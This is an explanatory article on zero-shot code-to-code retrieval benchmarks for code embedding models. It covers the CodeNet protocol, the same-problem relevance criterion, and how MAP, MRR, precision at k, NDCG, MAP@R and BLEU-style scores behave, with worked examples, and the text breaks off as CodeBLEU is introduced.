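# Zero-shot code-to-code retrieval as a test of code embedding models: its metrics and its same-problem criterion of relevance

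## What the test is and how it is run

Zero-shot code-to-code retrieval tests code embedding models, which are neural networks that turn a piece of source code into a list of numbers. A tester picks one program as the query, ranks a pool of other programs by how similar their numbers are to the query's, and checks whether programs written for the same programming problem rank near the top. "Zero-shot" means that the model has not been trained on the task. *UniXcoder* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposed the test as one way to evaluate the model of the same name. Other groups have since run the test, or close variants of it, on newer models.

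Engineers use embedding models to search large codebases, find duplicated code and spot known kinds of vulnerability. These uses all depend on programs with nearby vectors being similar in the way that matters for the task, which is often what the programs do when they run. A retrieval score is easy to compute, but it may not be evidence of this similarity.

### From a program to a vector

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, write an embedding model as a function

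$$f_\theta: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs (programs, in this case), $\theta$ is the parameters that training adjusts, and the output is a vector of $d$ numbers. Training moves the vectors of related inputs together and those of unrelated inputs apart. Which inputs count as related depends on the training data, so two models can disagree about similarity even if both are working correctly.

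A tokenizer first splits the program's text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols such as `+=`. The tokens then pass through a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of the tokens around it. UniXcoder has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The final layer's vectors are called the last hidden states. A program of 200 tokens therefore yields 200 vectors, but the test requires a single vector for the whole program.

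Guo and colleagues take the average. If $h_1, \dots, h_n$ are the last hidden states of a program with $n$ tokens, its vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The older alternative is to keep the state of a special token that the tokenizer puts before the text to represent the whole sequence. Guo and colleagues used one of these two methods for each model they compared with their own. Many recent embedding models are built from text-generating language models, in which each token has access only to the tokens before it. Only the last token's state can reflect the whole program, so it is the natural one to keep. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a test of search for coding agents, lists last-token vectors for Qwen3-Embedding, jina-code-embeddings and nomic-embed-code, and an average for pplx-embed. The listed vectors have between 896 and 4,096 numbers.

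The recipe depends on the tester as well as the model. Guo and colleagues averaged UniXcoder's token states, while *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?* (2024), a study of code search with English queries, used the special token's state from the same model. Two scores reported for UniXcoder may therefore be based on different vectors. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) addresses this by using the recipe and similarity measure that each model's makers recommend.

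Input length is also limited. Guo and colleagues cut every program at 512 tokens, so any code after that point does not affect the vector. The models in *Agent Retrieval Bench* have limits between 32,768 and 40,960 tokens, far more than a typical contest solution needs.

To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, most testers compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

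Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, because only direction counts. Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026), in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, also tried straight-line distance and found that cosine did as well or slightly better in every configuration.

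The score depends only on the order of the cosines. A model that gives every pair of programs a cosine between 0.90 and 0.99 can still score perfectly, as long as pairs that solve the same problem have the highest cosines.

The model encodes each program alone, without access to the query. This makes the method fast, since a search engine can compute the vectors of a whole archive in advance. Models that process the query and a candidate together tend to be more accurate, as Venuta and colleagues note, but they have to run again for every pair. An embedding model doesn't re-examine the programs when it compares them, so the ranking can reflect a small difference between two programs only if their vectors already do.

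### The protocol

Guo and colleagues took their programs from CodeNet, a large public collection of programming contest submissions that IBM released in 2021. They used 11,744 programs in Ruby, 15,594 in Python and 23,530 in Java. Together these solve 4,053 problems, with an average of about a dozen programs per problem across the three languages. Guo and colleagues call them "functions", but the examples in their paper are complete programs that read input and print an answer.

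The test then runs as follows.

1. The model encodes all 50,868 programs, each cut at 512 tokens.
2. The tester chooses a query language and a target language. Three languages give nine combinations, from Ruby–Ruby to Java–Java.
3. Every program in the query language serves as the query once. The tester computes its cosine with each program in the target language and sorts those programs from the highest cosine to the lowest.
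4. A candidate counts as relevant if it solves the same problem as the query. Every other candidate counts as irrelevant.
5. Each ranking receives an average precision, a number that rises as the relevant programs move up. The mean over all queries is the mean average precision (MAP) for that pair of languages, and the mean of the nine MAPs is the overall score.

Step 4 is the same-problem criterion, and the meaning of the score depends on it. The label comes from the archive, which lists each submission under the number of the problem its author was trying to solve. The tester never runs a program or compares two outputs.

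### Alice, Bob and the cards

Guo and colleagues use a card game as their example. $N$ cards lie on a table, each with a number on it. Alice and Bob take turns picking up one card, Alice first, until none remain, and each player's score is the sum of the numbers on their cards. Both play as well as possible. The program must print Alice's score minus Bob's.

The game sounds like a problem about strategy, but the best move is always the largest card left. AtCoder's editorial for *Card Taking Game*, a nearly identical problem on the Japanese contest site, gives the reason: a player who takes a smaller card loses the difference and leaves the large one for the opponent. So it is enough to sort the cards from largest to smallest and deal them out alternately. If $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge a_{(N)}$ are the sorted numbers, the answer is

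$$a_{(1)} - a_{(2)} + a_{(3)} - a_{(4)} + \dots$$

With the cards 5, 1, 8 and 3, Alice gets 8 and 3, Bob gets 5 and 1, and the answer is 11 − 6 = 5. The paper prints one solution in each of the three languages, and each computes this number in a slightly different way.

| Language | Order of the cards | How the program divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | Sorts, then reverses, so that the largest comes first | Takes cards off the front of the list, adding them in turn to `alice` and to `bob`, and prints the difference |
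| Python | Sorts with `reverse=True` | Keeps a single total, `ans`, and multiplies the card at position `i` by `(-1)**i`, which is +1 for Alice's cards and −1 for Bob's |
| Java | Sorts with the smallest first | Reads the array from the back, adding cards on odd turns to `a` and on even turns to `b`, and prints the difference |

Suppose the Ruby program is the query and Java is the target language. A perfect ranking places the Java program shown above and any other Java solutions to the card game ahead of the rest of the 23,530 candidates. All three programs sort a list, but so do many solutions to other problems. The names `alice` and `bob` appear only in the Ruby program. The Python program doesn't keep separate scores for the two players, so a line-by-line comparison with the other two fails at the step that computes the answer.

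### Why test without training

Guo and colleagues wanted to judge the vectors themselves, but they also had a use for the search in mind. Someone who needs to move a program to another language could look for an existing program in that language that does the same thing. This works only if the pool contains such a program, which is nearly certain in a contest archive but not in an ordinary company's codebase.

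The other motive is the cost of labels, since someone has to decide which programs are equivalent before a model can be trained or tested on them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Soft-Labeled Contrastive Pre-training for Function-level Code Representation*, call this work "labor-intensive and costly" and point out that many programming languages have no labelled data for code-to-code search. A model has to work in those languages without training on the task, so a zero-shot score gives a more realistic forecast of how it will perform. The contest archive also avoids the expense of labelling test data, because its submissions already come with labels.

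Retrieval by shared problem is older than the zero-shot form. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmarks for models of code, includes the POJ-104 dataset, which comes from a teaching site that automatically judges students' programs. The dataset holds 104 problems, with 500 student programs in C or C++ for each. A model is given one program and must retrieve the other 499 for the same problem. The score is again MAP.

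Models are normally fine-tuned before being tested on POJ-104, meaning that an existing model is trained further on examples of the task. Lu and colleagues set aside 64 problems for training, 16 for validation (the checks that guide training) and 24 for the test. Guo and colleagues followed this practice with UniXcoder, training it for two passes over the data. The tuned model cannot have learned solutions to the test problems during fine-tuning, but it has been trained on 64 other problems to treat solutions to the same problem as similar. In the zero-shot test, the model gets no such training, so its ranking depends on whatever sense of similarity it gained from its earlier, general training.

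That earlier training may still have prepared the model for this test. UniXcoder was trained on 2.3 million functions with their comments, in six programming languages that include Ruby, Python and Java. One training objective encodes the same piece of code twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, and raises the cosine between the two resulting vectors while lowering their cosine with the vectors of other code. Another trains the network to generate a function's comment using that function's vector. UniXcoder was therefore trained extensively to make vectors for code, but not with this test's labels. It is uncertain how far even that is true of newer models. Sun and colleagues disclose the sources of their data and the release years of their models, but they do not claim that the material was absent from the models' training data.

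Later versions of the test keep the same-problem criterion but change most other details. Venuta and colleagues also draw on CodeNet, but keep only submissions that the contest judge accepted and remove near-duplicates (programs with almost all the same tokens). They take 250 problems with exactly 300 solutions each in C++, Java and Python, use one random solution per problem as a query, and count how many of the first 50 results are relevant. Sun and colleagues use 3,712 problems from another contest site, Codeforces, and keep one solution per problem in each of C++, Java and Python. A query in one language therefore has two correct answers, one in each of the other languages, and the model succeeds if either is among the first ten results.

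| Set-up | Problems in the test | Relevant programs per query | Relevant share of the pool | Training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POJ-104, Lu and colleagues | 24 | 499 | about 4 in 100 | yes, on 64 other problems |
| Guo and colleagues | 4,053 | a handful | a few in 10,000 | none |
| Venuta and colleagues | 250 per language | 299 | 4 in 1,000 | none |
| Sun and colleagues | 3,712 | 2 | about 3 in 10,000 | none |

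Scores from different set-ups need to be compared with care, because the odds of a correct blind guess vary widely (fourth column). They are about 1 in 24 in the test part of POJ-104, but perhaps one in several thousand in the set-up of Guo and colleagues. The same model could therefore score 80 on the first and 20 on the second.

### Same problem, same text, same behaviour

Guo and colleagues show three card-game programs and conclude that, because all three solve the same problem, they "have same semantics in different programming languages." Venuta and colleagues make the same inference more generally, stating that all accepted solutions to a CodeNet problem are functionally equivalent. "Functionally equivalent" has two senses, and the card-game programs show the difference between them.

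Two programs are functionally equivalent in the strict sense if they give the same output for every input, and in a weaker sense if they do so for every input that a stated specification allows. The three card programs expect the number of cards on the first line and the cards themselves on the second. They give the same output for any input of that form with numbers of ordinary size. Their outputs differ if the first line is 3 but the second holds four cards, 5, 1, 8 and 3. The Ruby program ignores the count, uses all four cards and prints 5. The Python program sorts all four, adds up only the first three terms and prints 6. The Java program never reads the fourth card and prints 4.

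So the three are equivalent in the weaker sense but not in the strict one. Only the weaker sense is a fair requirement for contest programs, since nobody wrote them to handle input that breaks the rules. A contest judge checks less than either sense requires. The card game appears to be AtCoder's problem "Card Game for Two", and the site lists 12 test files, three of them samples, for an accepted Python solution by the user vykk (*Submission #7090575*).

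Researchers who study duplicated code grade similarity on a different scale, the clone types. Venuta and colleagues give the usual definitions. The Python card program can illustrate them:

- **Type 1** clones differ only in spacing, layout and comments. A copy of the program with a comment at the top is one.
- **Type 2** clones may also differ in the names of variables and in literal values, such as the numbers written into the code. Renaming `ans` to `difference` gives a Type 2 clone.
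- **Type 3** clones may in addition have statements that one copy has and the other lacks.
- **Type 4** clones have different text and do the same thing. The solution by vykk is a fair example: it sorts the cards with the smallest first, takes them off the end of the list in a loop and uses a counter to tell whose turn it is.

The three solutions in different languages are also Type 4 clones, if the scale is applied across languages. Types 1 to 3 describe how closely two programs' texts agree, while Type 4 brings in behaviour. A program can therefore closely match another's text but behave differently, which makes it a behaviour-changing near-copy. For example, the Python program contains the expression `range(0,N)`, which makes the loop start at the first card. Changing the 0 to a 1 alters only one literal, so the copy is a Type 2 clone, but it skips Alice's best card and prints −3 instead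 of 5 for the cards 5, 1, 8 and 3.

If the pool contained that near-copy along with the Ruby and Java solutions, and the query were the original Python program, a model whose vectors reflect behaviour should rank the Ruby and Java programs above the near-copy, while a model whose vectors reflect text should do the reverse. The protocol of Guo and colleagues does not deliberately include such cases, and most of the wrong candidates are solutions to unrelated problems, which tend to differ from the query in both text and behaviour. A model could therefore rank well by recognising a problem's topic, its input format or the words programmers tend to use for it. Sun and colleagues define "functional abstraction" as the capacity to place functionally equivalent code close together whatever its syntax, language or mechanics, and they use same-problem retrieval to measure it. Whether a high score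 shows that a model represents what programs do depends on how the score weights the ranking, how good the labels are, and how the model ranks candidates when similarity in text and similarity in behaviour would give different orders.

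## How MAP, MRR and precision at ten are computed and what each leaves out

For each query, a model ranks the whole pool, which may contain tens of thousands of programs. To score the ranking, the tester labels each program 1 if it counts as relevant and 0 if it does not. Here $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is the label at rank $k$, $N$ is the number of candidates and $R$ is the number of relevant ones. The common scores combine these labels in different ways.

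### The formulas

Precision at $k$ is the relevant share of the first $k$ results:

$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{rel}(i)$$

P@10 takes no account of the order within the first ten results, or of anything from rank 11 on.

Top-$k$ accuracy is a cruder measure: it is 1 if the first $k$ results include at least one relevant program and 0 otherwise, so its mean over all queries is the share of searches that succeed. Sun and colleagues use it with $k = 10$. Image-search researchers call it Recall@$k$, as Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) do in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. The name is confusing because "recall" elsewhere means the share of all relevant items that a search finds.

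Reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first relevant program, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is its average over queries. A query scores 1 if that program is at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 2 and 0.1 at rank 10, and relevant programs further down the list do not affect the score.

For average precision, imagine a reader who goes down the list and, at each relevant program, works out what share of the results so far has been relevant. AP is the mean of those shares:

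$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} P@k \cdot \mathrm{rel}(k)$$

If the search returns only part of the pool, a relevant program that never appears contributes zero to average precision (AP), as *Image Retrieval And Classification Using Local Feature Vectors* (2014) specifies. MAP is the mean of AP over all queries.

NDCG starts from a sum called the discounted cumulative gain. The University of Virginia's *MP2* (2021), a programming assignment on search engines, gives it as

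$$DCG@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{\mathrm{rel}(i)} - 1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The numerator allows for grades of relevance such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. With only two labels, 0 and 1, it equals the label, so each relevant program at rank $i$ adds $1/\log_2(1+i)$. NDCG@$k$ is the DCG divided by the DCG of a perfect ranking, which puts all the relevant programs first, and it runs from 0 to 1.

MAP@R comes from Musgrave and colleagues, who built it from two older ideas. R-precision is the relevant share of the first $R$ results, so a perfect ranking always scores 1, however many relevant items there are. It ignores order within those $R$ results, and Musgrave and colleagues therefore put AP's precision terms in its place:

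$$MAP@R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R} P@k \cdot \mathrm{rel}(k)$$

This is AP with the sum cut off at rank $R$. (The formula is for one query. The reported score is again a mean over queries.)

### Two rankings of the same four programs

Suppose that four programs in the pool solve the query's problem. System A places them at ranks 1, 2, 9 and 10, and system B places them at ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average precisions are

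$$AP_A = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{3}{9}+\tfrac{4}{10}\right) = 0.683$$

$$AP_B = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{4}{5}\right) = 0.679$$

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.683 | 0.679 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 |
| P@10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Top-10 accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| R-precision | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| MAP@R | 0.500 | 0.479 |

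Which system is better depends on what the person searching wants. Reciprocal rank suits a developer who needs one working example to translate into another language and can stop at A's first result. It may still overstate A's advantage. B's user looks at one wrong program before finding a right one, which takes perhaps half a minute, but B scores 0.5 to A's 1, a gap as large as the one between B and a system that never finds anything. A and B are equally useful to a developer who will recognise a right answer on sight and is willing to look at ten results, and top-10 accuracy correctly gives both systems the same score.

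An engineer who has to remove every copy of a faulty routine needs all four relevant programs, which takes reading five results with B and ten with A. B is plainly better for this job, but A has the higher AP because its two hits at the very top make up for the long wait for the other two. B also has a much higher R-precision. AP better suits a user who is equally likely to stop after the first, second, third or fourth relevant program and who cares what share of the results read by then were relevant.

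P@10 suits a reader who looks over a page of ten results in no particular order. It also suits a two-stage search engine, in which an embedding model picks a shortlist and a slower model then sorts it. Venuta and colleagues study the first stage and point out that no later step can recover a relevant program missing from the shortlist. Order within the shortlist does not matter at that stage, so A and B should tie. NDCG suits readers whose attention fades gradually. Its discount is mild enough that a relevant program at rank 10 still counts for 0.29 of what it would at rank 1.

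Musgrave and colleagues wanted MAP@R for comparing embedding models. It does not describe how a real person searches, since nobody knows in advance how many relevant programs the pool holds. They drew three artificial sets of vectors, some with much better separated classes than others, and all three scored close to 100% on Recall@1. They also give a hypothetical query with ten relevant items. Recall@1 is 100% whether only the first of the top ten results is relevant or all ten are, but MAP@R is 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. MAP@R was also steadier during training. The correlation between one check of the model and the next was 0.81 for MAP@R and 0.73 for Recall@1, which suggests that less of the variation in MAP@R was noise.

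How good a model appears depends heavily on the metric. On CUB200, a standard image dataset, one model that Musgrave and colleagues trained had a P@1 of 68% and a MAP@R of 27%, computed from the same vectors and queries.

### How many programs are relevant

With four relevant programs, P@10 cannot exceed 0.4, and both A and B are already at that limit. In general the ceiling is

$$P@k \le \frac{\min(R, k)}{k}$$

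In Guo and colleagues' test, the Python pool holds about four programs per problem on average, so a P@10 of 0.35 would be close to perfect. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, each query has two correct answers, so the highest possible P@10 is 0.2. A P@10 of 0.35 would be poor on POJ-104, where each query has 499 relevant programs.

Venuta and colleagues avoid this problem by never letting $k$ exceed the number of relevant programs and by discarding queries that have too few. A perfect score is then always possible. On their CodeNet data they report P@50 with 299 relevant programs per query, so a perfect score requires finding only 50 of them, or about a sixth. These are also the easiest to find, since any 50 will do and the model can return the solutions nearest to the query, which are likely to share its method and style. A model that ranked 50 relevant programs first and scattered the other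 249 at random through a pool of almost 75,000 would have a P@50 of 1 but an AP of about 0.17.

The same benchmark contains an extreme case of scores reaching a ceiling. One of its datasets comes from BigCloneBench, a collection of Java methods labelled by clone type, and in one part of it the relevant programs are Type 2 clones of the query. All 23 model versions that Venuta and colleagues tested, from networks released in 2020 to models more than sixty times their size, scored 98 out of 100 there. This score can't help anyone choose between the models, and the exact tie suggests that the last two points depend on the data rather than the models.

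Reciprocal rank has the opposite problem, because a high score becomes easier to get as $R$ grows. If just one of the 299 relevant programs is a near-duplicate of the query, almost any model will place it first and score 1. The other 298 could be at the bottom of the list, and the AP would then be below 0.01. How often this happens depends on how carefully the data has been cleaned. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021), who presented IBM's collection in *CodeNet*, compared programs by their Jaccard index, the number of tokens two programs share divided by the number found in either. They treated a pair as near-duplicates if the index was above 0.9, or above 0.8 when repeated tokens were also counted, and kept such pairs out of the ready-made test sets they extracted.

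High top-$k$ accuracy becomes easier to reach in the same way, even by chance. A random ordering has at least one relevant program among its first ten results about 35% of the time in the test part of POJ-104, and about 0.3% of the time in the pool of Sun and colleagues.

### The size of the pool

A random ordering also gives a baseline for AP. The chance that rank $k$ holds a relevant program is $R/N$. When it does, each of the $k-1$ places above it holds another relevant program with probability $q = (R-1)/(N-1)$, so the expected precision at that rank is $(1 + (k-1)q)/k$. Adding up over all ranks gives

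$$E[AP] = q + (1-q)\,\frac{H_N}{N}, \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}$$

For large pools, the chance level is close to the share of the pool that is relevant, plus a small term for relevant programs that land near the top by chance. If the pool in the example contained only the ten programs that A and B rank first, a random ordering would average 0.53, and neither system's score of 0.68 would be impressive. In a pool of 1,000, the random average is 0.01, and 0.68 is a strong result. The chance level is about 0.042 on POJ-104 and about 0.0007 for a query with six relevant programs among the 23,530 Java candidates of Guo and colleagues.

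A larger pool lowers the scores of good models too, but by different amounts. Suppose the tester adds wrong candidates until there are ten times as many, spread over the same range of similarity. B now has ten wrong programs above its four relevant ones instead of one, so the relevant ones fall to ranks 11 to 14 and AP drops from 0.679 to 0.19. A's top two results stay where they are. Its other two relevant programs now have 60 wrong ones above them instead of six and fall to ranks 63 and 64, but A's AP falls only to 0.53. The two systems' scores, almost equal on the small pool, now differ widely, although none of the vectors has changed.

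Testers sometimes enlarge the candidate pool on purpose. In a related task where the queries are English descriptions, Lu and colleagues replaced the usual 1,000 candidates with an entire test set of 19,210 to make the task harder.

Results from Puri and colleagues show the effect on real programs. They represented Java submissions from CodeNet as parse trees, which record each program's grammatical structure, and tested two models. One was the neural network from *MISIM* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a code similarity system. Puri and colleagues hid the labels on the tree's nodes, so this network's input was only the shape of the program. The other was a graph matching network (GMN), which processes two trees together. This takes a lot of computation, so they used three small test sets. The table gives their MAP@R scores. The column for random orderings is calculated from the formula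 above, with the sum cut off at $R$ and the query left out of the pool, and is not from their paper.

| Test set | Candidates | Random ordering | MISIM, shape only | GMN, shape only | GMN with node labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 problems, 5 solutions each | 19 | 0.126 | 0.472 | 0.679 | 0.985 |
| 3 problems, 300 solutions each | 899 | 0.115 | 0.194 | 0.432 | 0.794 |
| 10 problems, 300 solutions each | 2,999 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.780 |

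When the test grows from 3 problems to 10, the shape-only MISIM network falls from 0.194 to 0.096. The random score falls about tenfold over the same step, so the network goes from less than twice the random score to eight times it. The 0.096 is therefore much better evidence than the 0.194 that the network can tell problems apart. The GMN with node labels falls only from 0.794 to 0.780. No fixed rate converts a score on one pool into a score on another, because the loss depends on how many wrong candidates each model already ranks too high.

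Some of the movement in the score may come from the choice of problems. Three problems are a very small sample, and the score would fall if two of them happened to be similar. The error margins that Puri and colleagues give cover a separate source of variation, the different random seeds used in five training runs.

### Different formulas with the same name

Papers do not always define MAP@R the same way. *Supervised Metric Learning to Rank for Retrieval via Contextual Similarity Optimization* (2022) uses the formula of Musgrave and colleagues and describes it and ordinary MAP as "equivalent bases for comparison". The two can rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, so they are not quite equivalent. If A's last two relevant programs move from ranks 9 and 10 to ranks 20 and 30, its MAP@R is still 0.500, ahead of B's 0.479, because results after rank 4 don't count. Its AP drops to 0.571,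 well behind B's 0.679.

A more serious difference is in the denominator. *Simple and Effective Balance of Contrastive Losses* (2021) uses a score called R-mAP, which treats the first $R$ results as the whole list. The sum is the same as in MAP@R, but it is divided by the number of relevant items among those $R$ results, whereas Musgrave and colleagues divide by $R$. System A has two relevant programs in its first four places, both at the top, so its R-mAP is a perfect 1, and would still be 1 if its other two relevant programs were last in the pool. System B gets 0.639. In *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (2020), the $R$ in mAP@R is the length of the list that the tester chooses to retrieve, which need not equal the number of relevant items.

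Descriptions of the score for POJ-104, the best-known test of this kind, differ. Lu and colleagues call it MAP in their paper but MAP@R in their instructions for the task. The instructions define MAP@R as the mean of average precision scores, each "evaluated for retrieving R most similar samples", with $R = 499$. This definition ends the list at R, as Musgrave and colleagues do, but does not specify the denominator of average precision. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the same dataset, *code_x_glue_cc_clone_detection_poj104*, refers to "Top K codes" with a "MAP score".

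Lu and colleagues list a score of 1.98 out of 100 for code2vec, an older method, which gives a clue to the formula used. A random ordering of the POJ-104 test pool would average about 4.2 on ordinary MAP and about 5 with the R-mAP denominator, but only 0.2 on the formula of Musgrave and colleagues. A trained model could do worse than chance, but it is unlikely to score less than half of what chance would give, so this row at least probably has $R$ in the denominator. (Lu and colleagues mark this score and three others with an asterisk, and those four may not come from their own evaluation.) If the POJ-104 scores do use $R$, they are lower than ordinary MAP would be for the same rankings and are not directly comparable with the MAP scores of Guo and colleagues.

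### Averages, and the query in its own pool

MAP's last step is to average over queries, giving each equal weight whether it has two relevant programs or 500. *Image Retrieval And Classification Using Local Feature Vectors* lists this as a limitation of the score. When every program in the pool is used as a query, problems with more solutions also supply more queries, so they count for more in the mean. Suppose one problem supplies 90 queries with an AP of 0.9 and another supplies 10 queries with an AP of 0.3. The mean over queries is 0.84, but averaging within each problem first and then across problems gives 0.60.

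Real archives can be about that lopsided. Puri and colleagues examined GCJ-297, a dataset of C++ programs for 297 problems from Google's Code Jam contests, and found that the 20 most popular problems account for half of all submissions. Those 20 problems, which are likely to be among the easier ones, would make up half of a mean over queries. That mean is a fair measure of how well the model handles a program drawn at random from the archive, but the mean over problems is a better measure of how many kinds of task it can handle.

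The mean over queries and the mean over problems are equal when every problem has the same number of queries. POJ-104 has 500 per problem, and Venuta and colleagues use one per problem on their CodeNet data. Even then, a large number of queries can make a score look more precise than it is. The test part of POJ-104 has 12,000 queries but only 24 problems, and the 500 queries about one problem are far from independent. Guo and colleagues also average over language pairs, so each pair with Ruby queries counts as much as each pair with Java queries, although there are half as many Ruby queries.

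A smaller decision is whether the query stays in the pool when it and the candidates are in the same language. A program's cosine with itself is 1, so a query left in the pool ranks first. If the tester also counts it as relevant, every query has a reciprocal rank of 1, and MRR cannot distinguish between models. AP also rises, but by different amounts for different rankings. In the worked example, this would put B ahead of A instead of behind it. A's relevant programs would be at ranks 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, for an AP of 0.771, and B's at ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for an AP of 0.810.

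The effect is largest for problems with only one solution in a given language. Such a problem scores 1 with any model if the query stays in the pool. Removing the query from the pool makes $R$ 0 and AP undefined, so the tester has to leave that query out of the test. Lu and colleagues do not count the query, since their $R$ is 499 "other codes". Venuta and colleagues keep queries and candidates in separate sets, with 250 queries and 74,750 candidates for each language.

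### Where the labels come in

All these scores depend only on the sequence $\mathrm{rel}(1), \mathrm{rel}(2), \dots, \mathrm{rel}(N)$. Replacing any program in the ranking with another that has the same label leaves every score unchanged, even if the two programs print different answers. So none of the scores, including MAP, MRR and P@10, can show that a "relevant" program behaves differently from the query or that an "irrelevant" one behaves the same.

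Both kinds of mismatch turn up in POJ-104. Ye and colleagues show two of its solutions to a problem that asks for all the digits in a line of text, and call them semantically equivalent. One reads each run of digits as a whole number and prints it, while the other prints the digits one character at a time. Given the text "room 007", the first prints 7 and the second prints 007. Ye and colleagues define equivalence as producing the same outputs on "a given set of inputs", so the two programs are equivalent if and only if that set has no numbers with leading zeros. A model that placed them far apart because of this difference would lose points on every metric.

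In the opposite case, two problems in the archive are the same, as Puri and colleagues found for problems 26 and 62 of POJ-104. In a pool that contains both, a query from problem 26 has 499 programs with the label 1 and another 500 that do the same job with the label 0. A model that recognised behaviour perfectly would place all 999 at the top with the two groups mixed, and its MAP@R for that query would be about 0.25. To score higher, it would have to separate the two groups by something other than what the programs do.

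A tester has to change the labels to change what the score measures. Venuta and colleagues do this for one of their datasets, where a candidate counts as relevant only if it was written for the same problem as the query and passes that problem's unit tests. They still compute precision in the usual way, but it now counts only programs that gave correct outputs when run on those tests.

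## Scoring the best match by text overlap: BLEU and CodeBLEU

A tester can also score a search without relevance labels by measuring how much the text of the first retrieved program overlaps with that of a reference solution. BLEU and CodeBLEU both measure this overlap. Their scores range from 0 to 1 (many papers multiply by 100), so a wrong program can still get a partial score.

Scoring by text overlap comes from code generation and translation, where a model writes one program and there is no ranking to score. According to *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* (2021), researchers took BLEU from machine translation to judge generated code, but they commonly judge code retrieval with ranking scores such as NDCG and MRR. An overlap score fits retrieval only if the tester treats the retrieved program as generated code. *Retrieval Augmented Code Generation and Summarization* (2021)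 does this for English queries, taking the first search result as the prediction. In one comparison, the keyword search method BM25 scored 4.90 out of 100 on BLEU and 16.00 on CodeBLEU, with no exact matches.

### Choosing the reference

Spiess (2023) built *STraceBERT*, a search tool for reverse engineers, who want to find source code resembling a program they can run but not read. Most of his queries are records of the calls that a Java method makes while running. He scores each search by the CodeBLEU between the first result and the method's own source code.

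One of his comparisons is a code-to-code search in which the embedding model CodeBERT encodes the source code itself. The query also serves as the reference, so the best possible answer is a copy of it. CodeBERT scored 98.71 when the pool included the methods being searched for, because it found exact copies, and 31.75 when the pool came from other projects. Randomly chosen methods scored 18.03 and 16.95 in these two settings, so a low score means little without a baseline. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) reaches the same view of BLEU and recommends it only for comparing models with each other or with a suitable baseline.

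In a contest archive, the reference can be another solution to the same problem. But a problem with 300 solutions has 299 possible references for each query, and the score depends on which one the tester picks. BLEU can use several references at once, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

### BLEU on a small example

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. For a candidate program $C$ and a reference $R$, the precision for length $n$ is

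$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\mathrm{count}_C(g),\, \mathrm{count}_R(g))}{\sum_{g} \mathrm{count}_C(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams in the candidate. The minimum stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating a matching phrase more often than the reference contains it. BLEU normally takes the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, $BP$:

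$$BLEU = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in tokens. Without the penalty, a model could score well by producing a very short text that was likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference is a Python function that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$:

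```python
def f(n):
    s = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        s += i
        i += 1
    return s
```

One candidate has the same first line but replaces the loop with the closed formula, `return n * (n + 1) // 2`. The other is the same loop with `<` in place of `<=`, so it stops one number too early. For $n = 10$ the reference and the formula return 55, and the faulty loop returns 45.

| | Closed formula (equivalent) | Loop with `<` (not equivalent) |
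|---|---|---|
| Single tokens matched | 9 of 16 | 24 of 25 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 15 | 22 of 24 |
| Runs of three | 4 of 14 | 20 of 23 |
| Runs of four | 3 of 13 | 18 of 22 |
| Geometric mean | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.57 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.89 |

Even the formula's 0.19 is inflated by the shared line `def f(n):`, which supplies every match longer than one token. Without that line, no two consecutive tokens would match. The score would then be zero, because the formula gives zero whenever any of its four precisions is zero.

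Some software offers smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small positive values. The documentation for *BLEU Score* in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, lists this as an option. It also explains that BLEU for a whole test set is calculated by adding up the matches and the totals over all pairs and then dividing, rather than by averaging the individual scores. Long programs therefore count for more, and one program without a matching run of four tokens no longer scores zero. Two testers could report different BLEU scores for the same retrieved programs if they differ in their use of smoothing or in how they combine the results.

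### The four parts of CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, set out to fix BLEU's neglect of syntax and meaning. Their score is a weighted sum:

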